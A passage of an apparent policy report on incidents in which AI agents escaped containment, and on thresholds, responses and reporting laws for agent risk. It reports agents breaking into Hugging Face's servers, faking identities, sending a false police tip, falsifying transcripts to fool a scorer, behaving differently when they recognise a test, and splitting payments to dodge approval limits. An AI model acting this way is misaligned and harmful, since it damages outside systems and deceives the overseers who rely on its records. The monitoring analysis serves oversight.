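| UK AI Security Institute's test | The institute's security team noticed odd data transfers | None found | 7 days from discovery |
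| False police tip | Anthropic found it later | Minimal; the tip ended up in spam | About two months |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers found the posts | A wiki full of agents' messages | Weeks, according to employees Reuters quoted |

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. These cases mostly support that. Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outsiders revealed the wiki incident. The UK institute did much better, which suggests that prompt detection was possible with the tools available in July.

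### Is Level 2 the right rating?

On 6 August, IST placed the first three incidents at Level 2. It reasoned that they had moved from test environments to production systems and that they shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

This depends on what counts as a production incident. If the agent has to be working in production, all three incidents were tests and belong at Level 1. IST in effect counts an incident if the damage occurs in production. That is the better reading for a warning system, because Hugging Face's servers were real regardless of what the agents were doing there.

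Once the incidents count as production incidents, though, Level 2 looks too low. IST identifies unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case. Two indicators in the same system is a criterion for Level 3. In the case of the fake identities in the UK test, IST identifies unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in one case is one of the criteria for Level 4.

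The incidents meet another Level 3 criterion because the behaviour had become more sophisticated. Earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same barrier in the test environment and stopped trying.

Evidence that came out after the rating strengthens the case for Level 3. Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents dividing up work and following one another's instructions, the kind of coordination described under Level 3. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people, but it still made the records less reliable.

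Level 4 is harder to justify. The Hugging Face agents undermined the controls that isolated them, which fits the second part of that level's definition. But serious incidents weren't widespread, and no single case clearly combined three indicators with both concealment and measurable harm. The written criteria therefore support Level 3, though Level 4 is arguable if meeting one part of its definition is enough.

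A scale based on harm gives a much milder result. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). All the incidents of 2026 were *deviations*, which cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of a national-level event. The more serious categories are *bounded loss of control*, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict loss of control*, which means human extinction.

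The two ratings are compatible, because IST's scale mainly tracks which dangerous behaviours have appeared, while Apollo Research's tracks how much damage they do. A regulator could record both. If it used only Apollo Research's scale, it would treat an agent that tries and fails to break into a hospital the same as one that never tries.

### How much the test conditions excuse

The developers emphasise that these tests differed from ordinary use. OpenAI states that its agents ran without the filters, system prompts and automatic review that protect its products, and that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation for incidents found by two outside testing partners. IST similarly reports that in all the cases it examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to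 the internet.

Someone deciding whether to use a released product has good reason to discount the incidents partly, but not entirely, because safeguards were missing. Their absence doesn't explain why the agents tried to attack. Suppose customers set 10,000 tasks that tempt an agent as strongly as the UK test did, and a filter stops 99% of attacks. At the UK test's rate of 10 in 122, agents would attempt about 820 attacks and eight would get through. Ordinary tasks are probably much less tempting, but the filter would still have to stop every attempt.

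A serious event that happened during a developer's test counts in full when the question is whether such tests endanger other people. Developers routinely lower safeguards to measure what a model can do, often with their most capable models. The risk from those tests is part of the risk from AI agents, and the organisations that the agents reach never agreed to take part.

Another defence is that the models thought the targets were fake. This is plausible for Anthropic's evaluations, where the instructions said so. The UK institute tested this explanation for its own incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A belief that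 the target was fake therefore can't be the main explanation in that scenario. Anthropic's own assessment in October called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The follow-up also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the drop in attacks less reassuring. The models may have become safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test.

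The Hugging Face agents' behaviour is even harder to excuse. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. This weakens the idea that the agents simply misunderstood their task. However, the investigators had only six days on site and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their work can't show how the behaviour developed during training.

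### A checklist for a new event

Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a new incident.

| Question | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Did it reach real systems or people? | Yes, even if the agent was in a test | No, everything stayed inside the test |
| What had people told the agent? | It broke a clear instruction or knew that the target was off limits | The instructions were missing or false |
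| Which safeguards were on? | The usual ones, and they failed | Someone had turned them off for the test |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | No, as with leaked data | Yes, quickly and completely |
| Who detected it, and when? | The victim or a journalist, weeks later | The operator's own monitoring, within hours |
| Have other models done the same? | Yes, including models from other developers | No, and attempts to reproduce it fail |

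The answers shouldn't be combined into a single score. Irreversible harm to real people is serious even if the other four answers are reassuring, because those answers mostly concern how likely the event is to happen again.

Many answers will be missing at first, which is no reason for reassurance. The instructions are often the hardest to get. IST asked for the evaluation prompts because they would help distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effects of badly written limits. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, which would answer most of these questions. Until then, readers should note the date of each answer and check it again when a fuller report appears.

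The false police tip shows how the checklist can separate a minor event from a serious weakness. The tip reached a real police site, but it did little harm and was easy to discard. The two months Anthropic took to detect and report it are more worrying. If an agent had instead sent a payment to a fraudster, the money would probably have been gone by then.

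## Choosing a threshold for concern

A single grave event can justify action. Otherwise, someone has to decide how far an indicator may move before a response starts. There are five methods for setting this threshold, each with a precedent in an older field.

| Method | Act when | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | Expected harm exceeds a level fixed in advance | Aviation and nuclear safety targets |
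| Comparison with people | Agents do worse than people at the same work | European rules for new transport systems |
| Departure from a baseline | An indicator leaves its normal range | Control charts in factories |
| Growth relative to use | Incidents grow faster than agents' activity | Epidemic surveillance |
| Disproportionate reporting | One kind of incident takes up an unusual share of a product's reports | Drug-safety monitoring |

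### A tolerable level of harm

The most direct method is to decide how much harm is acceptable and work back to a maximum failure rate. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear rules set two thresholds, described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

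Suppose a company accepts losses of up to $1 million a year from serious agent errors, and each one costs $200,000 on average. It can tolerate five a year. If its agents take 50 million actions a year, the threshold is

5 / 50,000,000 = 1 in 10 million actions

If activity doubles, the threshold has to fall to 1 in 20 million.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the company needs, by the rule of three, about 30 million actions without a serious event. That would take about seven months. Even an agent whose true rate is below the threshold will often fail this test. It would pass only 22% of the time if its rate were half the threshold, and 74% of the time if its rate were a tenth of the threshold.

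Aircraft makers can't fly a new design for a billion hours to measure how often it fails, so they break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same for AI. For example, a large wrong payment might require the agent to make an error (1 in 10,000 actions), an automatic check to miss it (1 in 100) and a person to approve it (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million actions, and a company can test each step with far fewer actions.

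However, each figure has to apply to the errors that got past the earlier steps. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed. If the company's staff did no better on errors that its check missed, the combined rate would be about 1 in a million, ten times the threshold.

Near misses are the other substitute for serious events. If the company's agents have 200 near misses for every serious event, five serious events a year correspond to 1,000 near misses, or about 83 a month. A 50% increase would bring near misses to 125 a month, which is far outside the usual variation. Serious events would rise from five a year to seven or eight, but the company would need several years to confirm the increase.

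This threshold works only while the ratio of near misses to serious events stays the same. If the agents get a new payment tool and one near miss in 50 then leads to a serious event, 83 near misses a month would mean about 20 serious events a year. The company should therefore re-estimate the ratio whenever it changes the agents' tools or supervision.

Nobody has agreed on a tolerable level of risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU's AI Act and the main US risk framework both require safety without giving an acceptable failure rate. They propose that a public authority set the rate and that developers then prove statistically that their systems stay below it. Their method tests a system against random disturbances to its inputs but not against deliberate attacks, so a payment agent could pass and still obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in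 an invoice.

Estimates of harm can also be too uncertain to support a numerical threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn AI companies' differing thresholds into common limits on expected harm. For cybercrime, it starts from an estimate of $500 billion in yearly damage worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI were only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to set a limit.

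### Comparison with people doing the same work

A company that can't say how much harm from AI agents is tolerable may be able to use the harm it already tolerates from its staff as a threshold. European transport regulation has a similar rule, called GAMAB after its French initials, that a new system must be no riskier than the best existing ones. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also defines its safety objectives by comparison, saying that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in other accidents.

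Human performance is a useful threshold because people have already accepted that standard. But people often make more errors than their records show, because nobody logs everything that clerks do. Suppose a company finds 2.5 wrong payments per 1,000 made by its agent and 2.0 per 1,000 made by its clerks. If its checks catch 90% of the agent's errors but only half of the clerks', the true rates are about 2.8 and 4.0, and the agent is safer. A fair comparison applies the same audit to equal samples of the agent's and the clerks' payments, matched for difficulty because companies usually give agents the routine cases.

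An agent can outperform the average clerk and still be more dangerous, because a thousand copies of it might all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand clerks won't do. The comparison should therefore include performance on the worst day as well as the average day.

The choice of baseline matters even more over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some AI developers compare their models with human performance, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while every comparison looks acceptable. If a company accepts each new version that is no more than 10% riskier than the last, the twelfth new version could be three times as risky as the original. Measuring human performance once and keeping it as a fixed baseline avoids this.

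### Departure from a baseline

Factories have used control charts for about a century. An engineer plots a measurement over time and investigates when it leaves the range that chance would normally produce. This requires a stable record, but not a judgment about how much harm is tolerable.

Suppose a company averages 10 agent incidents a month. If incidents are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. An alarm at two standard deviations above the average would go off at 17 incidents, and one at three standard deviations would go off at 20.

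| Alarm rule | False alarms while the average stays at 10 | Average time to an alarm if it rises to 15 | If it rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more in a month | About once in 3 years | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| 14 or more, two months running | About once in 5 years | 4 months | 2.2 months |
| 20 or more in a month | About once in 24 years | 8 months | 1.9 months |

No rule is best in every column. The alarm at 20 almost never goes off needlessly, but it would take eight months to detect a 50% rise in incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations set and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. They can use the figures in a table like this one to set those limits.

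The false-alarm rates depend heavily on incidents being independent. If the same 10 incidents a month came as two outbreaks of five on average, the count would reach 17 or 20 only in a month with at least four outbreaks, which happens by chance about once in seven months. The alarm expected to go off falsely once in 24 years would then do so almost twice a year. Where incidents cluster, the company should chart outbreaks instead of incidents.

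A control chart can also miss a slow change. Abraham and colleagues tracked 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025, adjusting for media attention and for the spread of the tools. From March 2022 the adjusted risk stayed above average for 43 months, but no month crossed their alarm line of two standard deviations above the average. This seems to be partly because the average included those 43 months, which raised the alarm line. A company should calculate its baseline from a period it has examined and found acceptable, and then keep it fixed.

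A threshold should specify how long a departure must last as well as how large it must be, and the period shouldn't be too short. Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on wording that three leading companies had published. It requires a model to make progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Like "two months running" in the table, the three-month condition keeps one strange result from triggering the response.

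### Incidents growing faster than use

A chart of raw incident counts will eventually trigger an alarm at any company that keeps adding agents. If use grows by 10% a month and the incident rate stays the same, the expected number of incidents rises from 10 to 17 in under six months. Comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of use avoids this false alarm. Abraham and colleagues use this comparison to mark "rapid expansion", one of the phases they adapted from epidemic surveillance.

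A workable rule is to act when the ratio of incident growth to growth in use is above 1 by more than chance would explain. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 180 in a quarter while use grows 1.5-fold. The ratio is 1.2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, so the risk per action may not have changed. If incidents had risen to 230, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the company should act.

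The deepfake data suggest that such a comparison can give an earlier warning than counts. Raw incidents surged only in 2023, while the series adjusted for exposure and attention shifted in March 2022. But Abraham and colleagues found this shift by looking back over the whole series, and they measured exposure by how many users had starred eight deepfake projects on GitHub. Someone watching in the spring of 2022 would have had a much weaker signal.

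This method can't detect a rate that is high but steady. If a company's agents deleted customer data every week from the start, and use and incidents doubled together, the ratio would stay at 1. The method works best alongside a limit on total harm.

### Disproportionate reporting

Regulators and researchers often have reports of incidents involving AI agents but no reliable measure of how much the agents are used. Drug regulators have the same problem. They don't know how many people took each drug, so they compare reports of side effects with one another. If 5% of all reports mention liver damage but 15% of the reports about one drug do, that drug deserves a closer look.

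For AI agents, the calculation might look like this.

| | Reports of deleted data | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| All other agents | 90 | 1,800 | 5% |

Agent A's share is three times that of the others. A common rule in drug safety flags a combination of drug and side effect when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Agent A meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 32.

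The method takes little effort and would work on existing collections of news reports and users' posts. But a low ratio is no evidence of safety, because the ratio is easily distorted. If 400 users complained that Agent A had overcharged them, its reports would rise to 600 and the share about deleted data would fall to 5%. The ratio would drop to 1 although the agent deleted as much data as before. An agent that is equally bad at everything would not stand out either. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but Agent A should be compared only with other coding agents, since they have more opportunities to delete data than shopping agents do.

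### How sure to be before acting

All five methods produce uncertain evidence, so a company also has to decide how sure it needs to be. That depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, L the loss from failing to act when the risk has risen, and p the probability that it has risen. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

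p > C / (C + L)

Here L is the extra loss from waiting, after subtracting what the response would have cost anyway.

Suppose a needless pause costs $20,000, and failing to pause when the risk has risen costs $180,000. The company should then pause if the probability of a rise is above 10%, even if it thinks a rise is unlikely.

To use the rule with a control chart, the company has to turn a count into a probability. Suppose that before seeing this month's figures, it saw a 10% chance that the average had risen from 10 incidents to 15. A month with 17 incidents is about 6.6 times as likely at the higher average, which raises the probability to 42%. The same calculation gives the count at which the company would pause under each view of L.

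| Loss from failing to act (L) | Pause if p exceeds | Incidents in a month that would justify a pause |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 18 |
| $60,000 | 25% | 16 |
| $180,000 | 10% | 13 |
| $380,000 | 5% | 11 |

People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the threshold. A company that counts only its own losses might put L at $60,000, while a regulator that also counts losses to customers and other firms might put it at $380,000. In a month with 13 incidents, the regulator would want a pause and the company wouldn't. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find the same conflict in their model of cyberattacks, where firms connected by contagion spend too little on prevention and the shortfall grows with the damage they could pass on. An argument about a threshold will often make more progress if both sides first state their values of L.

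The threshold in the last row of the table, eleven or more incidents, is reached in about 42% of normal months. A company that paused its agents at that threshold would therefore do so about five times a year. A better plan is to start with a cheaper response, such as spending $2,000 on a search of the logs, and pause only if the search finds something.

Under this rule, the threshold should also vary between actions. When nobody can reverse an action, L is larger, so less evidence should be enough to stop it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how to set intervention thresholds as an open question, and suggests that adapting them to reversibility and task importance could work better than keeping them fixed.

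### Fixed triggers or expert judgement

A company can fix a number in advance and commit to acting when an indicator crosses it, or it can ask experts to look at the evidence each time. The main argument for fixing the number is that people reason differently once they have something to lose from a pause. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and to ensure that someone acts on the results of a risk assessment. OpenAI's staff used their judgement when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Under a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the test, they would not have had to decide whether to continue.

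Many companies' published commitments don't include a numerical threshold for concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 22% for its risk indicators. The company had promised to measure its models' accuracy on biology benchmarks but hadn't said what accuracy would be concerning.

The argument for judgement is that people know relevant things that numbers leave out. For example, the Loss of Control Observatory's figures for July looked less alarming to anyone who knew how low June's had been. A numerical threshold can also create a false sense of precision, because a mechanical rule treats scores just above and just below it as opposite results. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.0 for how much its models improve experts' performance in a trial related to biological weapons, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note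 that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no margin of error, so the result is as consistent with crossing the threshold as with staying below it.

Those who favour fixed triggers can reply that experts also make mistakes, and that their mistakes are harder to find afterwards. Nobody has yet properly tested how well expert panels read incident data. On the other side, supporters of judgement can reply that a fixed number still leaves someone with discretion over whether an event counts as an incident. A manager who wants to avoid a pause can argue about that instead of the threshold.

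Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. The nuclear precedent partly supports this view. The NRC's policy treats its safety goals as goals, not limits, even though it has decades of data and far better risk models than anyone has for AI agents.

For most companies, it is probably best to set a fixed trigger and leave room for judgement about what follows. Crossing the threshold would automatically start a reversible response that causes little disruption, such as requiring approval for every deletion. Experts could lift it, but only by giving written reasons within a set time. The company then couldn't avoid a decision by doing nothing, and a misleading count would lead to a few days of extra approvals. When an event can't be reversed, waiting for the experts may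 do more harm than stopping the agent unnecessarily, so the trigger should stop it outright.

### Combining indicators

Watching more indicators increases the number of false alarms. If a company tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 2.7% monthly chance of a false alarm, like the chart with its line at 17, at least one will go off in 42% of normal months. Requiring two alarms in the same month reduces this to about 10%. Real indicators are rarely independent, though. If the incident and near-miss counts come from the same log, one logging fault can set off both.

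Another approach is to limit the combined severity of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget, which assigns each failure points for its severity and allows a set number of points per 1,000 requests. A system is healthy below 50% of the budget, at elevated risk from 50% to 80%, at the warning level from 80% to 100%, and in breach above 100%.

Suppose the budget is one point per 1,000 payments, and minor errors score 1 and serious ones 10. An agent that makes 20,000 payments has a budget of 20 points. Seven minor errors and one serious one use 17 points, or 85% of the budget, which is a warning. Seventeen minor errors give the same result, so the total doesn't show whether any of the errors were serious. The weights also reflect a judgement that a serious error is exactly ten times as bad as a minor one, which readers of the percentage may never see. An agent that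 makes 200,000 payments could make 19 serious errors and still be within budget.

Averages hide problems in a similar way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages create false confidence. If one agent gets much worse while another improves, a company's average error rate can stay flat.

Campos and colleagues pair indicators instead of adding different kinds of measurement together. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Each threshold for the risk indicator comes with a minimum for the control indicator. For example, a company might tolerate two fraudulent payments a year. If fraudsters fool its agent 10 times a year, its checks have to stop at least 80% of those payments. If they fool it 20 times, the checks have to stop at least 90%. The company can work out any one of the three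 numbers (tolerance, danger and control) from the other two. With the same tolerance, a company whose supervision stopped only 54% of harmful actions could let its agent be fooled about four times a year.

Most organisations will find a few pairs like this easier to act on than a single score. Serious events, such as the deletion of customer records, should not be combined with other indicators.

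### When a measure becomes a target

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to change the number without changing the risk, a problem economists know as Goodhart's law. Koessler and colleagues list it among the arguments against risk thresholds, since a company that is forbidden to exceed a set level of risk has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

There are many ways to keep an AI agent indicator under its threshold without reducing the risk, and most don't require lying. A team can reclassify incidents as near misses, or split each job into more tool calls so that the rate per call falls. If a company is judged against its own past record, a bad first year makes later years look better. Reviewers with a backlog target can meet it by approving requests faster. A developer can also choose a threshold that nobody outside the company can check. Anterola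 and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal tests, and that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors come under pressure to follow.

Agents can also game a threshold. If payments above $1,000 need approval, an agent that has trouble getting a $1,800 invoice approved might pay it as two invoices of $900. It could do this without being told to, since agents have already worked around other restrictions unprompted. Measurements of the model itself can also be unreliable, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

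Some attempts to game a threshold can be detected. If an agent made 60 payments between $950 and $1,000 last month but only eight between $1,000 and $1,050, a person or an agent is probably avoiding the $1,000 limit. A sudden fall in near misses while incidents stay level suggests that staff have stopped reporting near misses. These checks work because they compare the targeted number with another that gaming would leave unchanged or make worse. For example, faster approvals shrink the backlog but also reduce the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

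It also helps if the people who count incidents don't answer to the people whose agents cause them, and if nobody's bonus depends on a low count. If a company punishes teams for the near misses they report, they will soon stop reporting them, and the company will lose the indicator it most needs because serious events are rare.

### The missing threshold for systemic failure

A company can use these methods to judge when its own agents have become too risky, but a regulator can't yet use them to work out what share of a sector's activity agents could carry out before one failure threatened the whole sector. No model of finance, health care or any other sector gives that figure.

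The nearest attempts to find a threshold come from finance, and they suggest that there may be no single percentage. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset and varied the share of AI traders from 0% to 100%, with the rest trading at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, a larger share of them always brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30%. This time, a larger share increased pricing errors, which reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. A market with 80% AI traders was therefore safer than one with 20% when their information was accurate, but more dangerous when it was false.

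The simulation had only three to five runs per setting, and real markets include people who would spot a bargain as well as random traders. But it shows why a limit on agents' share could be too high or too low. A regulator would also have to know how many agents rely on the same information.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that a few hundred agents all selling after one fake headline were enough to crash their simulated market. That number depends on how much selling the market can absorb, so it doesn't apply to a real exchange. *WolfSociety* (2026) examines how the number of harmful agents needed for a collapse changes with population size, which is another reason not to apply a percentage from a small simulation to a whole economy.

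Nagaraj and Lee's model has a critical point, as epidemics do, but it concerns the connections between agents rather than their share of activity. If a compromised agent has links to eight others and a 10% chance of passing the fault along each link, it infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out, typically after reaching about five agents in all. With 12 links, it infects 1.2 others on average, and the fault can spread through much of the network. Agents could therefore remain at 5% of a sector's activity and still cross the critical point by becoming more connected. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

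The data needed to choose a threshold don't exist yet. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no body of studies on the combined effect of large numbers of agents on a market. Financial authorities have tools for stopping a crisis from spreading, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that these tools focus on human failure, not on failures that arise between agents.

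Until someone fills the gap, a regulator could base a threshold on how much failure a sector can withstand. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that individual firms define in advance "how bad is too bad", for wrong results as well as for outages. A regulator could set a similar limit for a whole payment system. Suppose the system could cope if 3% of a day's payments failed, and 40% of agents' payments depend on one model. An outage of that model would exceed the limit once agents made more than 7.5% of all payments, because 40% of 7.5% is 3%.

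That calculation covers only an outage. It leaves out agents that all make the same bad decision and faults that spread from one agent to another, so the safe share could be well below 7.5%. Even this simple calculation needs two figures that regulators mostly lack: the share of payments that agents make and the share of those payments that depend on each model.

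## Responding when a threshold is crossed

A company or regulator that sets a threshold also has to decide what to do when an indicator crosses it. The possible responses range from closer monitoring, which disrupts little, to suspending the agents, which can halt a business. An organization that has planned only for suspension will hesitate to use it, but planning only for closer monitoring leaves no stronger response if the problem gets worse.

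### Matching the response to the risk

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend basing the response on how urgent the harm is and whether it is reversible. Frequent, fast-spreading harm needs prompt containment, while harm that builds slowly leaves time for monitoring and early adjustment. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, thresholds and tests should come before release. People should also remain able to take over the system, restrict its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

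Abraham and colleagues link responses to their six phases of incident growth, while the Institute for Security and Technology has a scale of warning levels but no responses for them. The table shows one way to combine the two, using the payment agent as an example.

| Response | Phase | Warning level | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | No recorded incidents, or rare ones | 0 or 1 | Staff search a sample of the logs every week |
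| Mandatory reporting | Rare, but outside tests | 2 | Staff report every wrong payment and near miss within three days |
| Audit and limits on use | Rapid expansion | 3 | An outsider checks the approval records, and a person approves all payments to new suppliers |
| Tighter limits | Endemic and unmitigated | 4 | A person approves every payment |
| Suspension | Any, if the safeguards have stopped working | 5 | The agent loses access to the account |

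The phases describe how often a harm occurs and the warning levels describe which dangerous behaviours have appeared, so they will sometimes point to different responses. When they do, it is safer to start with the stronger response and relax it if an investigation finds little. Under this table, rating the summer 2026 incidents at Level 2 would have required the developers to report, and rating them at Level 3 would also have led to audits and limits.

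Some responses shouldn't depend on the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose fixed safety rules for systems that affect critical infrastructure or vulnerable people. These rules would apply even before anyone had recorded an incident.

### Who decides, and when the measure ends

A response plan should name the person who decides and a deputy for nights and holidays. Making it easier to stop an agent than to keep it running also helps. For example, any engineer on duty could be allowed to stop an agent alone, while someone senior who doesn't run the project would have to agree to restart it. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June could in effect decide to continue the test.

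The plan also needs a rule for ending the measure, or a temporary limit may become permanent because no one thinks to lift it. Suppose a company normally has 10 wrong payments a month and starts requiring approvals after a month with 17. It could drop the requirement after one month with 10 or fewer, or wait for two such months in a row.

| Rule for ending the measure | Average wait if the true average is back to 10 | Average wait if it is still 15 |
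|---|---|---|
| One month with 10 or fewer | 1.7 months | 8 months |
| Two such months running | 4.7 months | More than 6 years |

Waiting for a second month adds about three months of approvals when the danger has passed, but makes it very unlikely that the company will relax too soon. Abraham and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before moving a harm to a milder phase, partly because the newest months always look better than they are until late reports arrive.

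Approvals reduce the number of wrong payments even if the agent doesn't improve. If it still proposes 15 a month and reviewers stop six, the company sees only nine, ends the approvals and goes back to 15 wrong payments a month. The rule for ending approvals should therefore count all the wrong payments the agent proposes, including those reviewers stop. The company can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers miss.

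A regulator can set a limit to expire after a fixed period, such as six months, unless it renews the limit and publishes its reasons. This forces someone to look at the evidence again.

### Thresholds already in law

Some laws use the number of users to help decide which companies face extra duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to assess their risks every year and undergo independent audits. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. This is one of several criteria the European Commission can use to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Providers of models classified this way must test them and report serious incidents.

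User numbers are easy to check but are a poor measure of what agents do. A service with 50 million users whose agents each make one tool call a month exceeds the threshold of 45 million users. A service with one million users whose agents each make 1,000 calls a month is far below the threshold, even though its agents make 20 times as many calls in total.

Other laws require reports after certain events. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", with separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education.

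| Law | What triggers a duty | Deadline for reporting | Date | Did it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | None for agent incidents | In force | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Arguably |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
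| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The deadlines of 2 to 15 days, the most precise in the AI Act, will therefore probably not apply to anyone for another year.

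A deadline also depends on when the clock starts. According to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Had the law covered Anthropic's break-in of April 2026, the clock would have started only when the company searched its old runs in July. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the clock slightly earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but neither rule helps if the developer doesn't search its logs.

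### What the laws would have missed

At a state hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack, the summer's best-known incident, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also didn't cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or the takeover of the German wiki.

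KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law didn't apply. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

New York's definition is similar, but its text suggests that the exclusion for evaluations is narrower than it sounds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

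- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

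Only the item on deception has an exception for evaluations, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts, so a similar case in New York next year might be reportable. The developer could still argue that the deception didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

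Under definitions like these, most of the incidents that companies and users have encountered so far would go unreported. An agent that sends $270,000 to a stranger or deletes years of students' work injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage. If the medical-records agent left out an allergy and a patient died, the hospital could reasonably call it an error rather than a loss of control. Because the duty to report falls on the model's developer, a firm that builds a payment agent on someone else's model would not have to report its incidents.

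Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The act applies to developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so an attack that, unlike the one on Hugging Face, involved only unreleased models could be harder to bring under the act.

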